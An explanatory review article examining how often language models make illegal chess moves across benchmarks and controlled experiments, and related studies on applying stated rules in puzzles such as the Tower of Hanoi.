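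This supports the objection that the benchmark partly measures whether a model answers in the required format. An early version of the harness accepted only exact action names. That worked well for OpenAI's models, but other companies' models had trouble, and the developer switched to a more tolerant parser.

A further experiment supports the objection more directly. Kolasani and colleagues took two reasoning models that often failed to follow instructions, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and combined each with models from the GPT-4.1 family. Several models proposed a reply, and a GPT-4.1 model wrote the final one. Counting a draw as half a win, this raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 32.3 to 62.9 percent and Gemini's from 41.9 to 78.9 percent, and no game broke off early. GPT-4.1 scored only 43.8 percent on its own, so it probably helped by following instructions more reliably than the reasoning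 models, not by playing better chess.

The objection has limits. The benchmark's designers also wanted to measure how well models follow instructions. And format trouble can't account for the 75 illegal moves per 1,000, because they all came in properly formatted replies. Some came right after the model had fetched the list of legal moves, so it failed to copy a move from that list. Still, the 71.9 percent isn't a reliable measure of how well models understand the rules of chess.

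### Changing what the model sees

Kolasani and colleagues also varied the harness for two reasoning models, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, both at low effort, with 30 games against the random mover in each setting. The scores below are percentages.

| Setting | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: board and legal moves on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
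| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Both in the prompt, moving the only action | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board as a FEN string, on request | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board as a FEN string, no legal-move list | 36.7 | 86.7 |

With 30 games, the standard error of a score can be as large as 9 points, so most of the differences for Grok 3 Mini could be chance. The gain for o4-mini, from 73.3 to 95.0 percent, is too large to be chance. The only change was from a board drawn in chess symbols to a FEN string, with the same rules, opponent and available legal-move list.

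The last row is best compared with the other FEN row, as the paper's appendix points out. The drawn board doesn't show castling rights or en passant, so a model without the list couldn't always work out which moves were legal, and Kolasani and colleagues therefore gave it the FEN string in that setting. Compared with the other FEN row, Grok 3 Mini lost almost 27 points and o4-mini about 8, though the second drop is small enough to be chance. The main text instead compares the last row with the standard setting and concludes that removing the list hurt Grok 3 Mini and helped o4-mini, which went from 73.3 to 86.7 percent. Because the FEN string was added at the same time, that rise is not good evidence that removing the list helped either model.

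Adding the earlier moves to the prompt cut the share of o4-mini's moves that were blunders from 11.2 to 1.6 percent, though its score rose by only about 3 points. The game record seems to help a language model make sense of the board, even though a player can in principle choose the best move from the position alone, as engines mostly do.

### Against a rated engine

For the stronger models, Kolasani and colleagues replaced the random mover with Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable skill. Its lowest level corresponds to an Elo of about 250 on Chess.com, and each further level adds 125 points. The strongest model they rated, o3 at low effort, had an Elo of about 758. The average Chess.com user has about 611, and the random mover, rated in the same way, has −122.

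A single rating describes o3's results rather poorly. It played about 33 games at each of six levels, always with Black, a disadvantage of about 35 rating points. A player of its rating should then score about 94 percent against the lowest level and 46 percent against the fifth, but o3 scored 82 and 72 percent. Against level ten, rated about 1375, it scored 3 percent. Perhaps the engine's levels, which are calibrated on people, are not spaced the same way for a language model.

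These results are for models from the first half of 2025. By June 2026, the project's *LLM Chess Leaderboard* said that the better reasoning models of 2025 had mastered both the instructions and the chess, which had been too hard for most models in 2024. The leaderboard now combines games against the random mover and Dragon into one rating, and separately reports how much of the maximum game length is played, on average, before a model breaks off the game.

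### Kaggle Game Arena

In August 2025, Google launched a competition on Kaggle, its site for data scientists, in which language models play each other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced a knockout exhibition of eight models for the public and a separate ranking in which every model would play all the others.

In the exhibition, a model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts. *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025), a Chess.com report, describes the first four matches, which all ended 4–0. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 forfeited all four of its games against o3 within eight moves. o4-mini checkmated DeepSeek-R1 only twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro's match against Claude 4 Opus was the only one with more checkmates than forfeits. If every game ended in checkmate or forfeit, illegal moves decided at least 8 of the day's 16 games.

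The Spectator reported that most of the games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification, so forfeits were presumably less common in the later rounds, which o3 won. But *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reported that 78 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the chess competition were due to illegal moves.

Kimi K2's comments on its own games suggest two causes for its illegal moves. In some positions it listed the pieces correctly but then moved one in a way it can't move. In others it placed pieces on the wrong squares, so its move was legal on the board it described but illegal on the real one. Pinhata also noticed that it played good moves while following known openings and ran into trouble once it left them. This observation comes from only four short games, but Pleiss and colleagues tested the same idea in controlled experiments.

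The full ranking came from many more games. Google had promised over a hundred matches between each pair of models, while the organisers mention more than 40 in their statement in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). The models played from text alone, without tools. o3 came first with an estimated human rating of 1686, and Grok 4 was second with 1395.

By February 2026, both had lost the lead to Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement. The announcement describes a large improvement over the Gemini 2.5 models but doesn't give illegal-move rates. Several newer generations of models have appeared since.

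### Models of late 2026

The most recent counts come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. This leaderboard gives each model the position as a FEN string and as a drawn board, along with all earlier moves and the model's own previous reasoning. The model gets one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. The leaderboard reports the share of moves that were legal on the first attempt, but does not report format errors separately.

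The last column of the table gives the calculated chance of at least one illegal first attempt in a 40-move game if slips were independent.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Rating | Games | Legal at first attempt | At least one slip in 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 11 | 98.2% | 52% |
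| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 (none) | 103 | 20 | 93.1% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 204 | 86.9% | over 99% |

The newest models still break the rules, but rarely. GPT-6 Astra's figure is fairly reliable because it rests on 61 games. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are less reliable. Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.8 percent amounts to about one illegal attempt in some 520 moves (13 games of about 40 moves each), and its rating could plausibly be anywhere from 2038 to 2449. Claude Fable 5.2's rate would correspond to about eight illegal attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra had no entry in mid-November.

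By the leaderboard's rough conversion, GPT-6 Astra's rating equals about 1760 on FIDE's scale, the level of a decent club player. However, it tried an illegal move in every fifth or sixth game, which would be unusual for a human player at that level.

Among models that make nearly all their moves legally, the legal rate is also almost no guide to how well they play. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from 2023, has practically the same legal rate as GPT-6 Astra but a rating about 350 points lower. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both at high effort, each made legal moves 99.7 percent of the time, but their ratings differ by 1,106 points.

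*Chess Puzzles* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, measures only the quality of moves. Epoch AI generated 100 positions in which the Stockfish engine finds a single best move, using games that began with six random moves by each side. None of the positions appears in any other source. A model receives each position as a FEN string and scores only if it submits the best move, so an illegal move and a legal second-best move both score zero.

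When Epoch AI published its chess puzzle benchmark in December 2025, no leading model reached 40 percent. Epoch has since revised the benchmark and rerun the models, so that figure is out of date. Five human players, most of them strong, each answered a sample of 20 puzzles and got between 40 and 75 percent right. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model has trouble with the rules.

### Why the rates differ so much

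o3 has a rating of 758 from Kolasani and colleagues, 1334 on the Lichess-based leaderboard and 1686 in Game Arena's ranking of August 2025. Part of the spread comes from the rating scales, since ratings from different groups of players aren't comparable, and part from reasoning effort, which was low in the first case. The rest comes from the rules of each test.

| Test | What the model receives | Legal-move list | After an illegal move |
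|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM CHESS* | Board on request, no earlier moves | On request | Up to three attempts per exchange, then a loss |
| Game Arena exhibition | Position as text | Optional in the harness | Up to four attempts, then a loss |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | FEN string, drawn board, earlier moves and reasoning | No | One retry; a second illegal move loses |
| Epoch's *Chess Puzzles* | FEN string | No | A wrong answer |

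The same model can get very different results in two tests if they allow different numbers of retries. If a model proposes an illegal move one time in five, and each attempt is independent of the last, it would almost never get through 40 moves without retries. With one retry allowed at every move, it would finish about 20 percent of its 40-move games, and with three retries, about 94 percent.

A model's attempts at a move are not independent, because a model that has misread the position will probably misread it again. Kimi K2 played its opening moves without trouble but failed four times in a row in each of four games, which would be very unlikely if its attempts were independent. How much a retry helps therefore depends on what information the model gets after the failure. *Game Arena*, Google DeepMind's documentation for the competition's harness, lists three versions of the second prompt: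 one repeats the question, another adds that the move was illegal, and the third also explains which rule it broke. In *LLM CHESS*, the error message contains the position as a FEN string, so a model that was first given a drawn board gets the position again in a possibly clearer form.

The number of recorded violations also depends on how the harness processes answers, even when the model stays the same. Game Arena's parser accepts moves in slightly wrong notation and tries to match them with a legal move. If a move is ambiguous, the parser picks one of the possible readings at random, whereas python-chess returns an error. The harness can also use a second language model to find the move in a long answer. Another option is to ask the model several times and play its most frequent answer, in which case a single illegal result loses the game.

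Epoch AI had a related problem with missing answers. An outside audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude often used up their token allowance before submitting a move. When this happens, the revised benchmark immediately asks the model for its best move, at its lowest reasoning effort. That hurried move may well be wrong, but it provides more evidence of the model's chess ability than a missing answer.

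For some models, the legal-move list has the largest effect. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, which provides no list, 13.1 percent of GPT-4's first attempts were illegal. In *LLM CHESS*, where GPT-4 could fetch the list, it lost none of its 33 games through illegal moves or wrong actions, which shows mainly that it could copy a move from a list.

The choice of positions also affects how often models make illegal moves. Claude 3 Opus gave illegal answers to 46.4 percent of the puzzles in the test from March 2024, but only 14.6 percent of its first attempts on the leaderboard were illegal. Puzzles skip the opening, and the ones in that test came without the earlier moves. Full games probably also make a model that keeps breaking the rules look better than it is, because it forfeits early and most of its recorded moves come from the opening, where legal moves are easiest to find. The gap was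 much smaller for GPT-4, with 18.3 percent illegal on the puzzles and 13.1 percent on the leaderboard, so a single correction factor would not convert results from one kind of test to the other.

More reasoning effort usually reduces illegal moves, up to a point. On the leaderboard, 92.4 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's moves were legal at minimal effort, 94.6 percent at low, 97.9 percent at medium and 98.3 percent at high. GPT-5.5 rose from 93.1 percent without reasoning to 98.0 percent at low effort, then fell to 97.6, 97.2 and 96.8 percent at the three higher settings. Those declines may be due to chance, with only 38 to 55 games at each setting, but they give some reason to doubt that longer reasoning will eliminate the remaining illegal moves.

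## Chess experiments that vary how familiar the position is

A full game mixes positions that appear in thousands of published games with positions nobody has seen before, so an illegal-move rate for whole games can't show whether a model breaks the rules more often in unfamiliar positions. A player who knows the rules may need longer when the pieces are placed at random, and will probably choose a worse move, but should not make illegal moves more often, because the rules are the same. If a model does, some of its legal play on ordinary boards presumably comes from something other than knowing the rules, such as having seen which moves usually follow.

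### Openings, random moves and random pieces

Pleiss and colleagues based an experiment on this argument, using three sets of 500 positions. The first set contains opening positions that each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of strong players' games. For the second, a program played ten random moves for each side from the starting position, and the researchers discarded any resulting position that was in the database. For the third, a program placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, with a few checks that the position was valid.

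Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text the models were trained on. If that text included a few of the random boards or lacked a few of the openings, that should shrink the difference between the sets rather than create one.

Each model received the position as a FEN string and had to recommend the best move, justifying it in at most three sentences. It had to write the move twice, in ordinary notation (Nf3) and as a start and end square (g1f3). The models were told that outside tools were forbidden and that an illegal move would count as a failed attempt. They received no list of legal moves and had only one try.

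The table gives illegal-move rates, with format errors counted as illegal. The rates for Gemini and Claude are for moves written in ordinary notation, and those for the GPT models are for moves written as start and end squares.

| Model (reasoning setting) | Common openings | After 20 random half-moves | Random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (minimal) | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (off) | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
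| GPT-5 (minimal) | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o (none available) | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-3.5 (none available) | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5 (moderate) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |

In ordinary notation, every GPT model at its lowest setting failed on at least 70 percent of the random boards. Changing the notation shifts the failure rates by a few points, but every model did worst on the random boards in both notations.

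For example, on one random board, White's king was in check, and the engine moved it out of check with Kb6. GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn and GPT-5 at minimal effort captured with a knight, but both moves left the king in check. GPT-4o's move was also illegal. GPT-5 at moderate effort identified the check and found a legal reply, but the move loses the game.

These rates are bad, but far better than chance. A random board has about 20 legal moves on average, so picking at random from the 4,032 possible pairs of squares would give a legal move about once in 200 tries. Gemini 3 Flash gave a legal move on nearly half the boards.

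### What moderate reasoning did for GPT-5

In five of the six rows, the models had to answer almost immediately. GPT-5 is the only model that Pleiss and colleagues also tested with much more reasoning allowed. Its illegal-move rate then fell from 65.0 to 12.4 percent on random boards and to zero in the other two sets.

GPT-5 used an average of 3,426 tokens per move on opening positions, 11,800 on positions after random moves and 16,953 (roughly 50 pages of text) on random boards. Pleiss and colleagues calculate that 1,000 tokens cut the average centipawn loss, which includes their penalty for illegal moves, by 22.5 percent on openings but by 3.8 percent on random boards. They take this as a sign that written-out reasoning mostly amplifies what a model has memorised.

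That calculation is weak evidence because it divides the total percentage improvement by the tokens spent, and an improvement can't exceed 100 percent. At almost 17,000 tokens per random board, even perfect play would have scored only 5.9 percent per 1,000 tokens, far below the figure for openings. Counting percentage points of legality instead reverses the order, with gains per 1,000 tokens of 3.1 points on random boards and 0.9 on openings, where there was little room to improve. Both calculations provide little evidence about how the reasoning works.

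The published rates imply that GPT-5 at moderate effort made about 61 illegal moves on the random boards in ordinary notation, about 59 of them when its king was in check. It made two on the 230 random boards without a check.

### Unfamiliar boards are different in other ways too

Check is the biggest complication in the experiment. The side to move is in check on 54.0 percent of the random boards, 3.4 percent of the boards after random moves and 0.4 percent of the openings. A player in check must get out of it, so most otherwise legal moves become illegal. In the opening set, ignoring this rule completely would affect a model on only two of the 500 boards. The jump on random boards might therefore come from a rule that models apply badly everywhere but that rarely matters in ordinary positions.

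Much of the rule-breaking on random boards seems to come from positions where the king is in check. Depending on the model, these positions accounted for between 57 and 97 percent of the illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity found that small networks trained on random games had a related weakness, in that most of their illegal moves were king moves.

But check can't explain the whole increase. Pleiss and colleagues reply that the rates also rise on boards without a check. GPT-4o's rate on such boards, for instance, rises from 32.7 percent after random moves to 51.7 percent with random pieces. The middle set is less dramatic evidence than the random boards but better evidence, because its boards have nearly all their pieces and slightly more legal moves than the openings. Gemini 3 Flash made 41 illegal moves there, and only 17 of the boards had a check. Even if it failed on all 17, it also failed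 on at least 24 of the other 483, or 5.0 percent, compared with 0.2 percent on openings.

Other differences remain. Random boards have about 24 points of material per side (a pawn counts 1, a queen 9) instead of 39, and the number of legal moves varies far more. Random play probably also produces more pinned pieces than sensible openings do. Pleiss and colleagues accept that they can't separate familiarity from structure, because a board unlike any in human games will also have a different structure. They claim only an association between familiarity and legality.

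Claude's 72.0 percent needs a separate correction. Anthropic's interface requires a cap on answer length, and the researchers set it at 1,024 tokens, which is more than enough for a move and three sentences. On 200 of the 500 random boards, Claude started reasoning in free text, against the instructions, and reached the cap. This happened once after random moves and never on openings. Reaching the cap probably accounts for most of the 14.4 percent of Claude's answers that contained no readable move.

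Pleiss and colleagues count the cut-off answers as failures because the prompt demanded a short reply in a fixed format. This is fair as a test of following instructions but rather harsh as a test of chess rules, because Claude was attempting the kind of written-out work that helped GPT-5 so much. Without the cut-off answers, its failure rate on random boards is 54.3 percent, though the remaining 300 boards are not a random sample. Even if a longer limit had made all 200 cut-off answers correct, the failure rate would still have been about 33 percent, some 15 times the rate on openings.

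The text format could also cause errors on random boards. Language models process text in chunks that were common in their training data, and the FEN string of a random board may break into unusual fragments. A model could misread the string and then apply the rules correctly to the wrong board. Pleiss and colleagues reply that depending on familiar chunks of text is itself a failure to generalise. That is right for someone who wants a legal move, but it is less convincing on whether the model has learned the rules, since a person can misread a diagram and still know how a knight moves.

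The experiment also has no human players for comparison. The researchers expect someone who knows the rules to become "slower, but not less rule-compliant" on a strange board. They cite a 2023 experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which experts and novices looked for double checks on boards that showed the pieces as either the usual symbols or letters. The letters slowed both groups, but error rates stayed under 1 percent. This gives the researchers' expectation some support, but replacing symbols with letters is a much milder change than scattering the pieces, and the players could see a board. A closer match for a model at minimal effort would be a person who reads a FEN string and must name a move at once, without drawing anything. Plenty of competent players would probably make illegal moves under those conditions.

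The results support the claim that models answering quickly rely heavily on familiar positions to make legal moves, and that GPT-5 still overlooked or mishandled checks after thousands of tokens of reasoning. Concluding that the models have no general grasp of the rules would be too strong, because one model made two illegal moves on 230 random boards where the king was not in check.

### Networks with known training data

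With a small network, researchers can choose the training positions themselves, which is impossible with a commercial model. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained three copies of a 25-million-parameter network on pairs of positions and best moves, then tested them on 300 checkmate puzzles. The copy trained on 13.3 million other puzzle positions gave a legal move 98.5 percent of the time. The copy trained on positions from games between chess engines managed 28.3 percent, and a copy trained on both sets 99.5 percent. (Unreadable answers count as failures.)

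Tang concludes that the kind of position in the training data is a dominant factor in whether the model's moves are legal, but the two training sets differed greatly in size. The engine games supplied only 54,681 positions, and the puzzles supplied about 240 times as many. The copy trained on the engine games also went over its small set many times, which encourages memorising. Too little data could explain the 28.3 percent result as well as the wrong kind of data could.

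With enough data, the effect of unfamiliar boards can be small. The chess network of Mészáros and colleagues, which was trained on over 500 million positions, rarely broke the rules on unfamiliar boards. It also played whole games of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and 99.36 percent of its moves were legal, compared with 99.92 percent in standard chess. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, 95.96 percent of its moves were legal.

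Illegal moves still became more common as the boards became stranger. But this network reads FEN strings and writes no intermediate steps, so a model can avoid high error rates with that notation and without written reasoning. Chess positions presumably make up a far smaller share of what general models learn from, and nobody trains those models mainly to make legal moves.

### Impossible boards and rotated boards

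In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models notice when a position breaks the rules. They gave the models 500 impossible boards, with faults such as two white kings, no black king or a white pawn on the first rank, and asked them to score each position in centipawns. The prompt told the models to check legality first, gave several of these faults as examples, and said to return an empty score and describe the violation if they found one.

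Rejection rates ranged from 96.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 44.2 percent for DeepSeek Chat. On a board with a white pawn on g1, where no white pawn can stand, DeepSeek Chat gave White a winning score and a 100 percent chance of victory. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also scored the position, while Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the misplaced pawn. Stockfish scored it too, so a strong chess program without a legality check can make the same mistake.

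A high rejection rate is good evidence only if the model accepts legal boards, and another of the tests shows that this is a real problem. Hu and colleagues took 500 legal positions without pawns and turned each by 180 degrees, so that a piece on a1 moved to h8. Pawns are the only pieces whose direction of movement depends on their colour, so without them the turned position should be worth the same as the original. (Some originals still allowed castling, and for those the researchers used Stockfish to confirm that the two values were close.)

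Each model scored the two versions within 300 centipawns of each other in at most 10.6 percent of the pairs. The six models left 355 original positions and 1,367 rotated ones unscored. In 1,324 answers on rotated positions, the model called the board illegal or impossible. In 818 of these, it said this was because one side had more than one king, although every one of those boards had exactly one king of each colour.

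The next table compares the rejections with these false alarms. The last column is calculated from the published counts for the 500 original and 500 rotated boards. "Up to" marks figures that include technical failures.

| Model | Impossible boards rejected | Legal pawnless boards left unscored |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | up to 31.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% | up to 21.2% |
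| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0% | up to 41.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% | 22.5% |

Grok 4.1 Fast refused legal boards almost as often as impossible ones, so its 55.6 percent result is weak evidence that it can tell them apart. GPT-5.1 distinguished them well. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only one of the six models that reasoned before answering, which may have helped it, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

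When a model rejects a position because of a phantom second white king, it is applying a correct rule to a board it has misread. Hu and colleagues suggest that models are used to FEN strings that start with Black's home rank and end with White's. In 444 of the 500 rotated positions, the white king stands on one of the two ranks nearest Black's side.

Mirroring the board from left to right changes the string less, because every rank stays in its place, and inconsistent scores were much less common. Between 27.2 and 76.0 percent of mirrored pairs received consistent scores. Swapping the colours of the two sides gave a similar range, from 32.2 to 77.4 percent. These sets used different positions, which included pawns, so the transformation may not be the only cause of the difference.

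A model may encode whether a board is possible without using that information in its response. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined game-playing models trained by reinforcement learning. Probes could separate legal from unreachable boards perfectly at every layer, though partly from simple piece counts. The models still proposed moves on both kinds of board. They had not been trained to object, so this is a weak test of whether they had learned the rules. The models in *Beyond Accuracy*, however, were explicitly instructed to object.

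### Stronger models

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of 84 chess studies of people, engines and language models, reports that research on language models now pays particular attention to how they represent the board and whether their skill generalises. However, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the random-board experiment with the leading models of late 2026. These models make a high proportion of legal moves in full games, but that doesn't show they would do the same on random boards, because few games produce positions that strange.

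The nearest evidence on how models read unfamiliar boards comes from *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took positions from online puzzles, played 14 random legal moves from each and asked models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, about the result. The models received both a drawn board and a FEN string. Across chess and two other kinds of task, the leading models could report what they were directly shown almost perfectly, but they had trouble tracking several changes and working out what an action would lead to. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. If that holds for chess alone, misreading the board should matter less for newer models, but working out whether a move leaves the king in check could well remain difficult.

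*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) keeps the standard rules of chess but asks for retrograde analysis, which means working backwards from a position to the moves that must have led to it. At high reasoning effort and without tools, GPT-6 Astra failed 22 of 24 attempts on the benchmark's 12 problems. It failed 18 of 24 when it could run code. Pricope chose most of the problems partly because the model had failed on them, so these counts exaggerate its weakness. In the wider pool of 58 problems, the model tried each problem twice without code and failed at least once on 47 of them.

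A model can also fail by making only legal moves but drawing a false conclusion about what the rules allow. One problem required a game of exactly 45 half-moves that ends in a given position. GPT-6 Astra, with code available, constructed a legal game of 47 half-moves and declared 45 impossible, arguing that a pawn on g6 would block a bishop's path to h5. In the known solution, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn gets there.

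## Experiments where the model knows or is given the rules

A model that makes an illegal move may or may not know the rule it broke. GPT-5 might leave its king in check because it does not reliably understand what check requires, or because it knows the rule but misapplies it on an unusual board. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking the model to state the rule first, or by including the rule in the prompt.

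### Correct definitions, wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers graded the definitions themselves and accepted 94.2 percent. They then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had correctly defined. The model had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. One editing task was to complete a haiku with a section missing.

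The models failed 40 percent of the writing tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. They got 27.5 percent of the yes-or-no answers wrong, published as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at writing examples, with 23 percent wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62 percent. Reasoning brought no consistent gain. DeepSeek-R1 failed about as many writing tasks as the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 and more of the editing tasks (52 against 36 percent).

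In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said, when asked, that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

The argument is that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, consistent ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one, so a correct definition is good evidence that the person can recognise a haiku. A small set of questions can therefore be enough to test a person, if nobody with a typical human misconception would answer them all correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers such a set correctly and still gets the concept wrong elsewhere. If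 models can do this, exams written for people overestimate how well models understand concepts.

A model might also have a consistent but slightly wrong idea of a concept. To test for this, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a counterexample and then, in a separate conversation, judge whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 percent of cases, which a consistent misconception can't explain. o3-mini did so in under 2 percent. (The published scores are again double these rates.)

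Mancoridis and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that one correct definition is weak evidence of understanding, even from a student. They therefore also required several correct yes-or-no answers before crediting a model with the concept, but this improved its later performance only modestly. The second is that people might fail these tasks too. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give people the test. This is a serious gap, because many people can define iambic pentameter and still write a line that doesn't scan.

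Some of the grading is also open to dispute. The yes-or-no questions on psychological biases used 40 posts, labelled by behavioural scientists, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Whether a post shows the sunk cost fallacy is partly a matter of judgement, unlike whether a chess move is legal. The formal definition of a potemkin is also strict. A single wrong answer is enough, so the definition doesn't separate careless slips from real misconceptions. Still, slips and disputed labels alone can't easily explain failure rates of 27 to 40 percent. These rates are good evidence that a model can state a rule correctly and still misapply it, but weaker evidence that models fail in ways no person would.

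### Tower of Hanoi with the rules in the prompt

Puzzles allow exact grading, and the prompt can state every rule. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, taking only the top disk of a peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave models these rules and a worked example with three disks, and asked for the complete list of moves. A simulator executed the list and recorded the first wrong move. The reported failure rates exclude answers that were not in the requested format.

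The number of moves grows quickly. The largest disk can't move until all the others are on the spare peg. Getting them there is the same puzzle with one disk fewer. The largest disk then moves once, and the others have to move again to land on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the smallest number of moves for $n$ disks, then

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1$$

Adding 1 to both sides gives $M(n) + 1 = 2\,(M(n-1) + 1)$, so $M(n) + 1$ starts at 2 and doubles with each added disk. Therefore $M(n) = 2^n - 1$.

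The next table gives the chance of a flawless solution if every move is right with the same probability and errors are independent.

| Disks | Moves | Flawless at 99% per move | Flawless at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models solved small puzzles well but failed on larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time, but its accuracy dropped sharply at around seven or eight disks and then fell to nearly zero. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew beyond that point, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

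The table shows why the steep fall is weak evidence for that. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate per move would make accuracy fall steeply as disks are added. However, a constant rate doesn't fit the rest of the data. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. At that error rate, a model would complete the 31-move five-disk puzzle only about half the time, far less often than Claude did. Claude must therefore have made more errors per move in larger puzzles. With 12 disks, it went wrong before move 50, although it got past move 100 with ten.

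In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is also there. The puzzle takes only 11 moves with three pairs, but Claude failed it, typically making its first error around move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large Hanoi solutions are more common on the web than large River Crossing ones, which would resemble the effect of familiar positions in chess.

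"The Illusion of Thinking" also tested models with a solution algorithm in the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, they received a short recursive procedure in pseudocode, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks as without it. If the models had failed because they couldn't work out a strategy, the algorithm should have helped. They more likely had trouble carrying it out, since a model following the procedure must still keep track of which disks are on which peg and which part of the procedure it has reached.

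The researchers repeated this with Checker Jumping, where red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding into the empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. Again, providing the algorithm made little difference. But the pseudocode for this puzzle tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so following it by hand is about as much work as solving the puzzle, and only the Hanoi version really tests whether a model can follow a given algorithm.

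### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply that credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, makes three main objections.

The first objection is that a full Tower of Hanoi solution can be too long for a model to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000 that Shojaee and colleagues allowed for several of the models. Lawsen's first draft put the limit at six or seven disks, on the assumption that models wrote out the full list of moves again at every step. Lawsen corrected the calculation after commenters pointed out that they don't. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that most models' accuracy collapsed well before they reached the token limit, but argues that they often cut the list short anyway.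 In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Lawsen also objects that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that holds three, but the first version of the experiment used such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. They succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for precise figures. The models clearly knew the algorithm, but writing it as a program is closer to stating a rule than to using one, because the computer that runs the program keeps track of the disks.

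In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their main conclusion. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the simulator found wrong moves early in the list. A model's decision to stop writing can't explain those early errors. They also tested whether the partly random choice of tokens caused the failures. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when the software always picked the most likely token. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles.

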